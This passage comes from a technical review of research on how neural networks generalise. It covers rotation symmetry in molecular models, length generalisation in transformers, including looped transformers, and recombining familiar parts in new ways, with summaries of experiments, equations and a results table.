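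The two studies are compatible if the quality of the unconstrained design matters as much as the symmetry. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used a fairly basic unconstrained design because they found ordinary transformers unstable on this task, and they used only models that fit on a single processor. *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs* (2026) offers some support for this reading. In its experiments, built-in information about directions and distances helped small models with little data, while larger models with more data seemed able to learn it. The most lasting benefit came from letting every atom exchange information directly with every other. This is also an architectural choice, but it expands what the network can compute, whereas building in a symmetry restricts it.

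Bigi and colleagues averaged predictions over a grid of rotations to get their materials scores, although this significantly changed only one of their measures. Small violations of symmetry can also change a result qualitatively. In one arrangement of titanium atoms, the forces cancel exactly by symmetry, so an equivariant model leaves the atoms in place even though the arrangement is unstable. The unconstrained model's slight errors pushed the crystal into a different, more stable structure. This may be useful when searching for stable materials, but not when studying the original arrangement.

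### What AlphaFold 3 shows

AlphaFold 3, published in 2024, is the best-known example of choosing not to build in rotation symmetry. It predicts the joint structure of proteins and other molecules. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* reports that it is much more accurate than many earlier specialised tools. The system starts from random atomic positions and repeatedly removes noise from them. According to *Blitz* (2026), it does this with a transformer that has no built-in equivariance.

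AlphaFold 2, the predecessor of AlphaFold 3, gave each amino acid its own frame of reference. This suits proteins, but many other molecules aren't made of amino acids. *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction* explains that working directly with atomic coordinates let AlphaFold 3 handle molecules in general. Dropping the frames therefore had a practical benefit besides any effect on accuracy.

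Brehmer and colleagues note that the designers used data augmentation to help the network learn rotational symmetry. During training, the designers also aligned the predicted and true structures before measuring the error, so that a correct structure in the wrong orientation was not penalised.

AlphaFold 3 shows that a system can be very accurate without built-in equivariance, but it doesn't show that equivariance would have been useless, because the rest of the design changed at the same time. *Deep Learning for Protein Complex Prediction and Design* (2026) reports more direct evidence from AlphaFold 2, where removing components one at a time showed that equivariance contributed little to the final accuracy. Neither result tests generalisation to unseen orientations. AlphaFold 3's input is a list of molecules, which has no orientation, and any orientation of the predicted structure is equally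 good.

Building in a symmetry may matter more when the model has to predict directions. *Predicting directional flexibility in proteins* (2026) predicts how far each part of a protein moves in each direction, given the protein's structure. If the protein is rotated, the predicted directions have to rotate with it, a property called equivariance. In that paper's experiments, equivariance was crucial for predicting the directions correctly.

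## Can a network handle problems longer than those it was trained on?

Unlike rotating a molecule, lengthening a problem usually makes it harder to process, because the network has to apply the same rule more times. A network that has learned the rule on short problems may not have enough computational steps to apply it as often as a longer problem requires.

### A fixed number of layers

A transformer turns each symbol of its input into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, every position collects information from other positions through attention, and an MLP then processes the result. Each layer handles all positions at once, but the layers run one after another, so a network with eight layers performs eight rounds of computation before it answers, whether the input has ten symbols or ten thousand.

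Some tasks need only a few rounds at any length. To find out whether a string has more 1s than 0s, for example, one position can collect information from all the others at once. Other tasks need more rounds as they grow. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of naming the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*. The network has to find John Lennon before it can look up Yoko Ono, and each further link in the chain adds a lookup that has to wait for the previous one. Earlier studies found that transformers do the first lookup in their early layers and the second in later ones, so the number of layers limits the length of the chain.

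A network can sometimes use fewer rounds by working in parallel. If the steps are simple operations, it can merge neighbouring steps in pairs each round, so 16 steps take only four rounds. But longer problems still need more rounds, and the network has a fixed number of layers.

### The right kind of memory

A longer problem may also need more memory. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks problems by the kind of memory a machine needs to solve them. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks to test whether a task's place in the hierarchy predicts which networks can handle longer inputs.

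Problems at the bottom of the hierarchy need only a fixed number of internal states. Arithmetic modulo 5 is one, because the running total has only five possible values. Reversing a string takes more, because the machine has to remember every symbol. It can do this with a stack, a pile on which it can reach only the top item. It adds each symbol to the stack as it reads it, then takes them off, last one first. Adding binary numbers is higher in the hierarchy and needs a tape, which the machine can read and write at any point.

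The researchers trained five kinds of network on short sequences and then tested them on longer ones. The first was a recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads one symbol at a time and updates a fixed-size list of numbers. The second was an LSTM, an RNN whose internal numbers can also work as counters. The other three were a transformer, an RNN with a stack as extra memory, and an RNN with a tape as extra memory.

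The plain RNNs and the transformers failed to generalise on any task above the lowest level. LSTMs also managed tasks that need counting. Only the networks with a stack or tape succeeded on tasks that call for one. Some of the other architectures did not really generalise on the harder tasks even with large amounts of data and long training, although they had enough capacity to fit the training data perfectly. Delétang and colleagues suggest that this may be a hard limit on what scaling can do.

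They ran each experiment from ten random starting points and reported the best result, so bad luck in training probably doesn't explain the failures. But the extra data only added sequences from the same range of lengths. Longer training sequences would at least have moved the point of failure. The networks also had to answer immediately after reading the input, without writing out intermediate steps. Even the networks with a stack or tape perform only one step of computation per symbol, which is too few for a task like binary multiplication.

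### Which tasks can a transformer extend?

Transformers don't fit neatly into the Chomsky hierarchy. As Delétang and colleagues note, theorists had already shown that transformers cannot recognise some patterns from its lowest level, yet can learn some tasks that need counters. Their behaviour on longer inputs also looked erratic. For example, *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) notes that transformers trained to copy short strings often fail on longer ones that contain repeated passages. A plausible reason is that the network finds its place by matching what it has just written against the original, and a repeated passage matches in several places.

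Huang and colleagues prove a theorem about when transformers should generalise to longer inputs. Suppose that for each length $n$, a transformer $T_n$ has room for $n$ symbols, gives the right output on every input of up to $n/2$ symbols, and is about as simple as any transformer that does so. The measure of simplicity includes the number of layers, the size of the weights and how strongly attention depends on position alone, which discourages accidental links between distant positions. The theorem covers tasks that one idealised transformer of fixed width could perform at every length, using position only in restricted ways, such as looking a fixed distance back. For these tasks, once $n$ is large enough, every $T_n$ is also right on inputs of up to $n$ symbols, twice as long as those it had to fit.

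The proof works because the preference for simplicity leaves only a finite number of underlying algorithms, and as $n$ grows, the longer training inputs rule out the wrong ones. In this setting, the training data therefore determine the answer for longer inputs, but only given an assumption about what counts as simple.

Researchers use a small programming language called C-RASP to tell which tasks a network can handle at lengths beyond those it was trained on. Its programs count how many earlier symbols meet a condition and compare the counts. A C-RASP program can easily check whether a string has more 1s than 0s, but none can check, for strings of every length, whether the number of 1s is odd.

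In experiments, C-RASP has predicted well which tasks transformers can extend to longer inputs. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) describes transformers trained on strings of up to 200 symbols and tested on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed high for patterns C-RASP can express and fell steadily with length for the others. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) also calls C-RASP highly predictive. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) adds that transformers fail to extend some tasks that they could in principle express.

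The theorem doesn't give the value of $N_0$. According to *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), later work showed that no procedure can compute such a length for C-RASP tasks in general. The paper proves better bounds for restricted parts of C-RASP, and notes that real transformers often generalise quite quickly. Real training also differs from the idealised version, because it never fits every possible input up to some length and doesn't explicitly minimise this measure of simplicity. However, Huang and colleagues argue that the usual random starting weights have a similar effect on the part of the measure that concerns position.

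### Positions that never occurred in training

Attention does not by itself account for the order of symbols, so designers usually add a position encoding, extra numbers that mark where each symbol stands. In the simplest version, the network learns a separate list of numbers for each position. If the training sequences have at most 40 symbols, the network never learns the list for position 41. A longer input is therefore out of distribution even if the task needs no extra steps. *Functional Interpolation for Relative Positions Improves Long Context Transformers* (2023), which proposes an alternative called FIRE, reports that transformers with such absolute encodings usually do poorly on longer sequences.

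One remedy is to give short sequences high position numbers during training. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) added a random number of up to 400 to all the positions in a batch of training examples, and concluded from its experiments that unseen positions were a main obstacle to handling longer sequences. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) also varies the positions at random. In one test, a network trained on sequences of up to 40 symbols reached good accuracy on lengths from 41 to 500 much sooner than a network trained directly on sequences of up to 500. This is because attention compares every position with every other, so long sequences take much more computation. The network trained on short sequences completed about 168 training steps per second, against 22 for the other.

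Like the rotated copies of molecules, these methods widen the coverage of the training data without changing the layers.

Another option is to leave out the positional encoding. In most language models, each position can attend only to earlier ones, which gives the network some information about order. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) compares transformers without an encoding to transformers with one of four encodings, on a range of reasoning and mathematical tasks. The transformers without an encoding generalised best to longer problems. Popular encodings, including the rotary encoding (RoPE), were poorly suited to generalising this way.

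If the answer depends on position in a specific way, though, the position encoding can determine whether a network handles longer inputs. Aguilar and colleagues devised a task in which the correct label depends only on how far a position is into a repeating cycle of, for example, 64 positions. The symbols are random and carry no information. They trained three designs on four full cycles and tested them on later positions. One was a transformer, and the other two, Mamba and S4D, carry a running memory along the sequence.

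All three designs had an error of at most 0.2% at the new positions when the encoding consisted of the sine and cosine for the exact cycle. With the transformer's original encoding, which uses sines of many preset frequencies, or with a learned list of numbers for each position, the error was between 96% and 99.5%, close to the 99.6% expected from random guessing. All of these networks had errors close to zero in the training range. As before, letting training adjust the frequency didn't reliably find the right one. Nearly all of the difference in error came from the encoding rather than the rest of the architecture, though this was a task in which only position mattered.

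### Writing out the steps

A language model writes its answer one piece at a time. Each new piece gets its own pass through the layers, with everything written so far as input. A model that first writes "the performer is John Lennon" can then look up his spouse in a later pass. A chain of twelve links then becomes twelve short lookups, so the number of layers no longer limits how long the chain can be.

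Having a model write out its intermediate steps in a "scratchpad" needs no change to the architecture, but the training data must contain such steps, or training must reward the model for producing them. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* reports that a scratchpad doesn't always help with longer problems, and that its format strongly affects performance. Writing out the steps makes the sequence longer, so the model may run into unfamiliar positions again, and it has to find the right earlier step in a growing amount of text.

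### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer gets its extra steps inside the network instead. In the version that Kohli and colleagues studied, it works as follows:

1. The network turns the question into lists of numbers, $h^{(0)}$.
2. A block of four layers processes these lists and produces new ones, $h^{(1)}$.
3. The same block, with the same parameters, processes $h^{(1)}$ and produces $h^{(2)}$. In general, $h^{(r+1)} = f_\theta(h^{(r)})$.
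4. After $R$ loops, an output stage turns the final lists into an answer.

With $R = 1$ this is an ordinary four-layer transformer. With $R = 2$ it does as much computation as an eight-layer transformer but has half as many layers to store. The user can choose a larger $R$ after training, which adds computation without adding parameters.

In the *Imagine* example, an ordinary network does the second lookup in its later layers, so it needs the fact about Lennon's marriage there. If training has stored the fact only in the early layers, the network cannot use it for the second lookup. A looped network runs the same block of layers again, so a fact stored anywhere in the block is available for both lookups.

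To test this, Kohli and colleagues invented 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts, each linking one entity to another through one of 200 relations. The training data contained every fact individually, as well as about 274,000 questions that combined two facts. But about 2,000 of the facts (5%) never appeared in these questions. The test questions combined those facts with each other, and the network had to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

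The network with one loop failed completely. Networks with two, four or eight loops learned to answer the questions. The two-loop network needed about 7,000 passes through the training data, and the four-loop network needed about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer network, which used as much computation as the two-loop network, never scored above zero on these questions, however long it trained.

The researchers decoded the numbers inside the eight-layer network and found that it often identified the right middle entity, the equivalent of John Lennon, but failed at the second lookup. The 2,000 facts had been used only on their own during training, so training did not push the network to store them in the later layers. Both networks had the same data and amount of computation, and the ordinary network had more parameters, so the looped network's advantage came from sharing parameters between loops.

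In the looped network, the ability took a long time to appear. The network first memorised the training questions. Much later, it could answer new questions about facts that it had seen in other combinations. It began to combine the remaining 5% of facts only once it could do this almost perfectly. Someone who had stopped training when the training score was perfect would have concluded that looping didn't work.

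### Longer chains, and too many loops

Kohli and colleagues studied longer chains in a smaller world of 200 entities and 2,000 facts. They began training with two-link questions and added a link whenever the network reached 95% accuracy. A network trained with six loops learned chains of up to 13 links, and one with eight loops learned up to 16. Chains can have more links than the network has loops because each loop contains four layers.

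These networks did poorly on chains longer than those in training when they ran for the same number of loops as in training. With more loops, the network trained with six handled chains of up to 17 links, and the one trained with eight handled up to 24. Extra loops helped only networks trained with more than four.

The eight-loop network had also trained on longer chains, which might explain its advantage. The researchers therefore trained several networks on the same chains of up to 12 links. The six-loop network reached 14 links, and the eight-loop network reached 19. A network trained with a varying number of loops, between two and eight, also reached 19. Both architecture and data evidently matter here, since the same eight-loop design reached 19 links after training on 12 and 24 after training on 16.

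Once a network has learned the rule, it needs little additional data to extend it to longer problems. The network with a varying number of loops needed more than 1.3 million training steps to master chains of up to four links, but very few more to reach 19. One that had mastered 20 links learned the 21st in as few as 50 steps when it was trained only on 21-link chains.

However, more loops help only up to a point. Kohli and colleagues measured how far the network's score for the correct answer exceeded its score for the highest-scoring wrong one. This margin rose with each loop to a peak, then shrank, so a network could lose an answer it had already found. The peak was lower for longer chains, so a smaller decline could lose the answer. The network with a varying number of loops stopped improving on unfamiliar lengths after about 15 loops. Feeding the original question back in at every loop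 had helped in earlier work on other tasks, but it didn't solve the problem here.

A network can use a rule to determine when to stop looping. An existing rule stops it when its answer hardly changes from one loop to the next, but this often happened too soon, while the answer was still uncertain. Kohli and colleagues got better results by also requiring the answer to be confident. This avoids unnecessary loops but doesn't enable the network to follow arbitrarily long chains.

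### Why the learned procedure decays

It isn't obvious why a looped network that has learned to look up one link and move on to the next should ever stop working. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, looked for the reason inside small looped networks trained on inputs of up to 12 symbols (a starting entity followed by up to 11 relations). They compared Kohli and colleagues' design with an earlier one that runs one loop per input symbol and feeds the question back in on every loop.

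The two designs had learned different procedures. The earlier one keeps the current entity in a fixed place, where the answer will appear, and its attention moves along the list of relations, one per loop. In Kohli and colleagues' design, the current entity itself moves along the list. When the researchers swapped in the internal state from another chain, the networks usually continued correctly from the new entity, even at steps beyond the training length, so they had learned a step they could reuse.

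In Kohli and colleagues' design, the network needs the right entity to be in the right place and in a usable form. An entity that the network has just computed is ready for the next lookup. After a few more loops, the researchers could still read the correct entity from the network's internal numbers 97% of the time, but the probability of the right next entity had fallen from 0.65 to 0.04. Adding one pattern of numbers, the average difference between newly computed and older states, brought that probability back to 0.70.

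The earlier design similarly marks relations as waiting or used. Replacing the state of the 14th relation with its used form reduced the accuracy of that step to 9.4%. Adding the waiting pattern restored accuracy to 93.8%, the same as without interference. The pattern came from earlier relations, within the training length, which suggests that the network uses the same marker for every step.

On much longer chains, these states deteriorate. The marker for a waiting relation keeps its strength up to about the 15th relation, then falls to roughly a third of that strength by the 23rd. The current entity's state deteriorates too. On inputs of 30 symbols, the earlier design got only 5.5% of steps 12 to 19 right. When the researchers replaced the entity's state with the one from a run on just the first 20 symbols of the same input, accuracy rose to 83.6%, even though the relations kept their states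 from the longer run.

The networks also have little ability to recover. The earlier design overwrites the previous entity at each step, so there is nothing to go back to. The other one leaves earlier entities in place, but they have aged and no longer support a new lookup. If an error ends the calculation and each step has a chance $h$ of going wrong, the chance of getting through $K$ steps is

$$S_K = (1 - h)^K$$

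A network with a 1% chance of error per step completes 82% of 20-step chains without error, but only 37% of 100-step chains. In the networks that Liang and colleagues studied, the chance of error can also rise as the states deteriorate, which makes the decline steeper.

These networks have only three layers and two attention heads per layer, so larger ones might preserve their internal states better. The two designs differ in several ways besides how they loop, and Liang and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one feature. Still, the results suggest that designers should look for ways to refresh the internal states, because running more loops doesn't repair them.

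### Right answers without the intended steps

A network can also answer long problems correctly without following every step. One of Liang and colleagues' tasks starts with a number $s_0$ and repeatedly multiplies and adds 1, keeping only the remainder after division by $M$:

$$s_k = (s_{k-1}\,x_k + 1) \bmod M$$

Suppose that $M = 50$ and the last two multipliers are 10 and 5. If $s$ is the value before these two steps, the first step gives $10s + 1$ and the second gives $50s + 6$, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 50, whatever $s$ is. The earlier steps therefore don't affect the answer, however long the problem is. If $M$ is a prime number and no multiplier is 0, different values of $s$ always lead to different answers, so every step can affect the answer.

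The earlier looped design handled longer problems for all five composite values of $M$ in the experiment, but only one of the three primes. Kohli and colleagues' design failed on the primes and succeeded on several composites. When $M$ was 50, the earlier design got the final answers right, but the correct intermediate values were hard to find inside the network until shortly before the end. For the one prime it handled, the intermediate values were much more complete.

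A high score on longer problems is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the procedure, unless the task rules out such shortcuts. The task with chains of entities rules them out because different entities always lead to different results. The earlier design generalised to longer chains in all six versions of this task, and Kohli and colleagues' design did so in three.

### A tiny exact model

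*Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (Ito, Puri and colleagues, 2026) presents a looped transformer whose accuracy did not fall on longer problems. It evaluates expressions in which brackets show the order of operations, such as ((2 + 3) * 4). An expression's depth is its number of nested levels of brackets, so this one has depth 2. After training on depths 1 and 2, the model solved every test problem at depths 3 to 30, some more than 40,000 symbols long. The version for Boolean logic, which works with true and false, has 280 parameters.

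Standard looped transformers with three different position encodings were trained on the same problems and given the correct number of loops at test time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at depths 2, 3 and 10. ListOps consists of operations such as taking the largest of several digits.

| Looped network | Arithmetic (chance 10%) | Boolean logic (chance 50%) | ListOps (chance 10%) |
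|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, learned positions | 100, 10, 5 | 100, 55, 48 | 98, 37, 7 |
| Standard, RoPE | 73, 18, 0 | 98, 50, 12 | 100, 43, 8 |
| Standard, FIRE | 100, 23, 3 | 100, 61, 44 | 97, 38, 12 |
| Ito and colleagues' design | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 |

Nearly all the standard networks were almost perfect at depth 2, but their accuracy then fell towards chance, mostly within one more level. Their arithmetic and ListOps figures are less reliable than they look, because only one of five training runs with each encoding learned the training problems well enough to be included.

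Kohli and colleagues' networks handled longer chains without this collapse, but they had trained on chains of 12 or more links. Two levels of brackets provide little evidence that the same procedure should be repeated at deeper levels. The tasks also differ, since an expression can branch, unlike a chain.

Ito and colleagues' model needs so little data because its design already contains most of the procedure. In each loop it keeps a running count of opening minus closing brackets and selects the places where the count is highest, which are the innermost expressions. It separates these from one another, evaluates each one and replaces it with the result, leaving everything else unchanged. For example, ((1 or 0) and (not 0)) becomes (1 and 1) after the first loop and 1 after the second. The model stops when no brackets remain.

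The researchers built in the counting, the selection of the highest count, the separation into parts, the rule that attention stays within each part, the replacement step and the stopping rule. They also forced the weights that control counting and attention to be whole numbers such as 0 and 1, which prevents small errors from accumulating. The network had to learn which symbols raise or lower the count, which kinds of symbol should exchange information, and the results of single operations, such as 2 + 3 = 5. It learned all of these in all ten runs on arithmetic and in nine out of ten on each of the other tasks.

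So the model learns the contents of a table and how to connect it to a procedure that people designed. This is still an achievement, since training could have failed to find an exact solution, and it supports Rocha and colleagues' claim that exact generalisation needs the right structure. But the result doesn't show that a network can discover the procedure. The design also relies on fully bracketed input. Ito and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't directly handle long addition, where digits carry from one column to the next, or text whose structure the reader has to work out.

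### The cost of looping in large models

Looping a large language model so that every layer runs twice roughly doubles the cost of training. The same money could pay for a model with twice as many parameters, which usually performs better. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) claim in *Loop the Loopies!* to have overcome this problem with Loopie, a looped model with 20 billion parameters. They compared it with an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model that took the same time per training step. Loopie was behind at first but overtook the other model after about 600 billion tokens (word fragments), and had the higher average score on eight standard tests.

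These results come from the developers, who matched the models by training time. They estimate that Loopie performs about 1.4 times as many basic operations. It can do this in the same time because it needs less memory and uses the chips more efficiently. The developers use only two loops because the benefit of further loops, relative to the computation they required, declined quickly.

Small models that loop many times have done well on puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes, but Loopie's standard tests don't measure performance on problems longer than those in training. Loopie also runs each layer twice before moving to the next, whereas Kohli and colleagues' smaller network runs through all its layers and then returns to the first. Loopie therefore cannot return to its early layers within the same pass to retrieve a fact stored there. The smaller network can, which allowed it to combine facts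 that had only appeared separately in its training data.

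## Does more data teach a network to combine familiar parts in new ways?

Kohli and colleagues' looped networks could combine facts they had never seen combined in training, because of their design. Whether an ordinary network can learn to recombine familiar parts from data alone is an older question, and the results of recent experiments seem to conflict. In one, an ordinary network handles nearly all new combinations once it has seen enough others, while in another, ten times as much data leaves accuracy at zero.

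### From an argument about minds to a test for networks

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that mental abilities come in groups, so that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They called this systematicity and explained it by supposing that thoughts have parts that the mind rearranges by rule. Nothing about a neural network guarantees that it will understand both sentences if it understands one, so they concluded that networks either fail to explain systematicity or explain it only by implementing a system of symbols.

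*COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2026) repeats Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni's example of someone who learns a new verb, "dax", and immediately understands "dax twice" and "sing and dax". In 2018 Lake and Baroni turned this idea into a test called SCAN, in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In one version, the training data includes "jump" only as a command by itself, while other verbs appear in many combinations. The recurrent networks of the time failed badly on new commands containing "jump". Other researchers later did well on SCAN with special architectures, artificial extra examples or different training methods, but according to *COGITAO* there is no consensus yet on the best architecture for such tasks.

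In CFQ (2020), a network translates questions into database queries. Its designers split the data so that individual words and rules are about equally common in training and test, while the ways they combine differ as much as possible. A follow-up, *-CFQ (2020), found that more data kept improving results but did not solve the problem. The networks may have been unable to recombine parts, or the added data may not have been the kind that teaches recombination. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need tasks whose parts they know completely.

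### A task whose parts are all known

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, constructed such a family of tasks. Each part, which they call a module, is a table of random weights. To make a task, they choose up to $K$ of the $M$ modules, multiply each by a strength between 0.5 and 1, and add the tables together. The sum provides the weights of a small network that turns 16 input numbers into 16 output numbers:

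$$y = \Omega\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_{k} z_k \Theta_k x\right)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $\Theta_k$ are the chosen modules, $z_k$ are their strengths, and $\Omega$ is a final table of weights that all the tasks share. The network under test receives $x$ and a description of the task, and must output $y$. It is an ordinary MLP, usually with four hidden layers of 1,024 units, and has no modules built into its design.

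The researchers withheld between 12.5% and 99% of the tasks from training, then measured performance on those tasks with $R^2$, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average. Performance improved as they increased the number of modules, the number of modules per task, or the share of tasks in training. Larger networks also did better when there were enough training tasks.

The number of training tasks that the network needed to reach an $R^2$ of 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks, so the necessary share fell as the family grew. If the network had needed a fixed share, training would soon have become impractical. There are 560 ways to choose 3 modules out of 16, but 906,192 ways to choose 6 out of 32, and even 5% of those is about 45,000. The actual families are larger still, because tasks can also use fewer modules and different strengths.

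How the researchers described the task made surprisingly little difference. With 16 modules and up to three per task, $R^2$ on withheld tasks was between 0.95 and 1.00, whether the description was a list of strengths, a sentence naming the modules, a scrambled code, or a few worked examples. Redhardt and colleagues repeated the study in a small grid world, where each module is a preference and the network has to choose moves that suit a mixture of preferences. Accuracy there was about 92% with the simpler descriptions and 82% to 84% with scrambled ones.

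### Why a plain network can do this

A network that memorised every task separately would need room for all of them. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a ReLU network can instead imitate the whole family to within an error of $\varepsilon$ using a number of neurons on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}} + M$$

The proof builds such a network. Its first layer reads the strengths and adds up the corresponding weights, which takes a number of neurons proportional to $M$. The network then has to multiply these summed weights by the inputs. ReLU units can't multiply exactly, but any product can be written with squares,

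$$ab = \frac{(a+b)^2 - (a-b)^2}{4}$$

and they can approximate squares closely within a limited range. The number of multiplications depends on the size of a module, not on how many modules there are. Going from 16 to 32 modules therefore at most doubles the neurons, while the number of six-module sets rises from 8,008 to 906,192.

Unlike the earlier tests with $x^2$, these tasks keep every input number and every strength within the range that training covered. Only the combination of modules is new. An approximation can be good enough here, without the exact match that Rocha and colleagues demand.

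The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but when training finds them is an open question. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that training tends towards simple solutions, and that memorising becomes increasingly complicated compared with composing as the number of modules grows. Their results fit this explanation, since the larger networks generalised better even though they had more room to memorise.

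Architecture still affected how much data was needed. The MLP could also learn to recombine the modules, but it needed more distinct training tasks than a transformer to reach the same score.

### Which combinations does training have to include?

Suppose the training set contains a tenth of the 560 sets of three modules. Those 56 sets have 168 places in total, so each of the 16 modules appears about ten times. If the researchers pick the sets at random, roughly a fifth of the 120 possible pairs of modules will never occur together, but every module will still appear with a variety of others. The other 504 sets are left for testing.

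A badly chosen training set of the same size can make the task impossible. Redhardt and colleagues identify two conditions:

- Every module must appear in training. A network has no way to learn what a missing module does.
- No group of modules may appear only among themselves. If two training tasks count as linked when they share a module, it must be possible to get from any training task to any other by following links.

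A pricing example shows why the links matter. Suppose a shop sets a block's price by adding an amount for its colour to an amount for its shape, and we have receipts for red and blue cubes and spheres, and for green and yellow cylinders and cones. If we add 1 to our estimates for red and blue and subtract 1 from our estimates for cube and sphere, the totals still match every receipt, but the predicted price of a red cylinder rises by 1. This is the earlier problem of two candidates that agree on the training range. No number of further receipts for the same blocks would show which estimate is correct, but a single receipt for a red cylinder would.

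When the researchers deliberately broke either condition, performance on the withheld tasks fell. Uneven module frequencies did less harm than one might expect. A few very common modules caused no problem, but a few very rare ones, mostly with a single training combination each, noticeably lowered performance. Redhardt and colleagues explain that a network can easily memorise a handful of cases, so it has little pressure to learn what the rare module does in general.

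SCAN's "jump" test is arguably an extreme version of this, because the training data only shows the verb on its own. People can understand "dax twice" after seeing "dax" once, presumably because they already know how verbs work.

### New pairs of visual properties

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) got much worse results when they trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, from scratch to name two properties of each picture. In the basic version, each property had three values, and training included six of the nine possible pairs, with every value appearing in two of them. The network was almost perfect on familiar pairs, but its accuracy dropped by 27% to 95% on the other three. With coloured handwritten digits, for example, accuracy at naming the digit fell by about 78%. In every dataset, accuracy fell much less for at least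 one property. In one dataset, for example, accuracy at naming a shape's orientation fell by only 3%.

These conditions favoured the networks because the researchers used the test pairs themselves to select the best version of each one, which nobody could do in practice. An image transformer did no better than ResNet-50.

They also raised the number of pictures of the same kind from 7,500 to 30,000, and to as many as 120,000 for two of the datasets, and still found drops of 60% to 80%. Each value appeared in only one pair, as if all cubes were red, all spheres blue and all cylinders green. A network can then name the shape from the colour alone and never make a mistake in training. The three pairs share no values, so they break the condition about links, and no number of such pictures could fix that. The experiment is good evidence that adding more pictures of the same pairs doesn't solve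 the problem, but it hardly tests what data can do in general.

The network's failure on the basic version is harder to explain, because the six pairs in that version include every value and form an unbroken chain. They therefore meet both of Redhardt and colleagues' conditions, so meeting those conditions evidently doesn't guarantee that a network will generalise.

Accuracy on new pairs rose when Uselis and colleagues added more values without adding pictures, and also when they kept the values fixed and added pairs. With less than 10% of the possible pairs in training, performance was no better than chance. With 25% to 75% of the pairs, accuracy reached 60% to 80%. It exceeded 90% on most of the datasets only when training included more than 75% of the pairs.

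That is a lot of coverage for a task that in principle needs very little. Suppose the network's internal numbers for a picture are the sum of a pattern for its colour and a pattern for its shape. The numbers for a red cylinder then follow from three other pairs:

$$u_{\text{red cylinder}} = u_{\text{red sphere}} - u_{\text{blue sphere}} + u_{\text{blue cylinder}}$$

Uselis and colleagues prove that if a network represents pictures in this additive way, and the patterns are sufficiently independent, two pairs per value are enough to classify all the rest correctly. The pairs must also link up, as they do here. Their networks came close to such a representation only after training on most of the pairs, which is more than they would have needed if they had already represented pictures this way.

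Pretraining on large datasets partly teaches a network to combine familiar parts in new ways. CLIP and DINOv2, two large pretrained image models, scored above 90% on some properties when the researchers assumed additive patterns and used two pairs per value. CLIP did best with colours and DINOv2 with shapes. Neither was reliable on every property, and a classifier trained on their internal representations kept improving with more pairs.

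Redhardt and colleagues also found that the better a network handled new combinations, the more accurately a linear formula could read the modules' strengths from its hidden layers. In the networks that failed, this information was partly lost in the deeper layers even when the input included the strengths explicitly, so giving a network the separate parts doesn't ensure that it will use them separately. The same relationship appeared in four image generators given prompts such as a panda with melons for eyes and a Hawaiian shirt. How well a linear formula could read the requested elements explained between 49% and 76% of the variation in success across types of prompt. These correlations don't establish that the representation causes the success.

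### One operation after another

In the blocks and in Redhardt and colleagues' tasks, the parts apply at the same time. In many other combinations, one operation works on the result of another. COGITAO generates tasks that require such sequences. A network receives a grid with two coloured objects and a code for the transformations to apply, and must produce the resulting grid. A single wrong cell counts as a failure.

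The generator offers 28 transformations, but each experiment on new combinations used only three. In one, training included moving up, rotating and mirroring, alone and in pairs, except pairs that combined moving up with rotating, which were kept for the test. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues trained four designs, each with about a million parameters, on five such experiments. The designs produced between 17% and 81% of the familiar combinations correctly, but at most 0.1% of the new ones. One of the four was a looped transformer, so looping, which had solved the combination of facts, didn't solve this problem.

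The researchers then increased the training set in the experiment with moving and rotating from 100,000 to a million examples, but accuracy on the new pairs stayed at 0.1% or less. Growing two looped designs from 1 million to 25 million parameters brought no noticeable gain either. In the run with a million examples, 73% of the outputs for new pairs matched what one of the training sequences would have produced, though this was much rarer in other runs.

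The same kind of network did better when all three transformations were movements. It got 30% to 51% of the new combinations right, with no clear trend as the number of examples grew. Movements are easier to combine because their effects add together, much as modules do in Redhardt and colleagues' tasks.

### When a new combination is not really new

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the disagreement in this field comes from how researchers build their tests. They trained small transformers to apply sequences of functions to strings of six letters. One function sorts the letters, another returns the most frequent letter, and another keeps only the vowels. Some sequences have the same overall effect, which they call composition equivalence. For the string "banana", sorting the letters and then taking the most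 frequent one gives "a", and so does taking the most frequent letter and then sorting. A network that has learned one of these sequences can answer the other without combining anything.

To remove it, they replaced the functions with random tables that swap each letter for another, so that no two sequences did the same thing. They trained on 80% of the sequences of a given length and tested on the rest. Transformers trained only on final answers scored 0% at every length from two to six functions. Transformers also trained on the intermediate strings were nearly perfect. A larger network with 12 layers instead of 3 showed similar trends, so the difference came from the content of the training examples.

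As with Kohli and colleagues' chained facts, training only on final answers doesn't push the network to compute the intermediate string in a form the next function can use.

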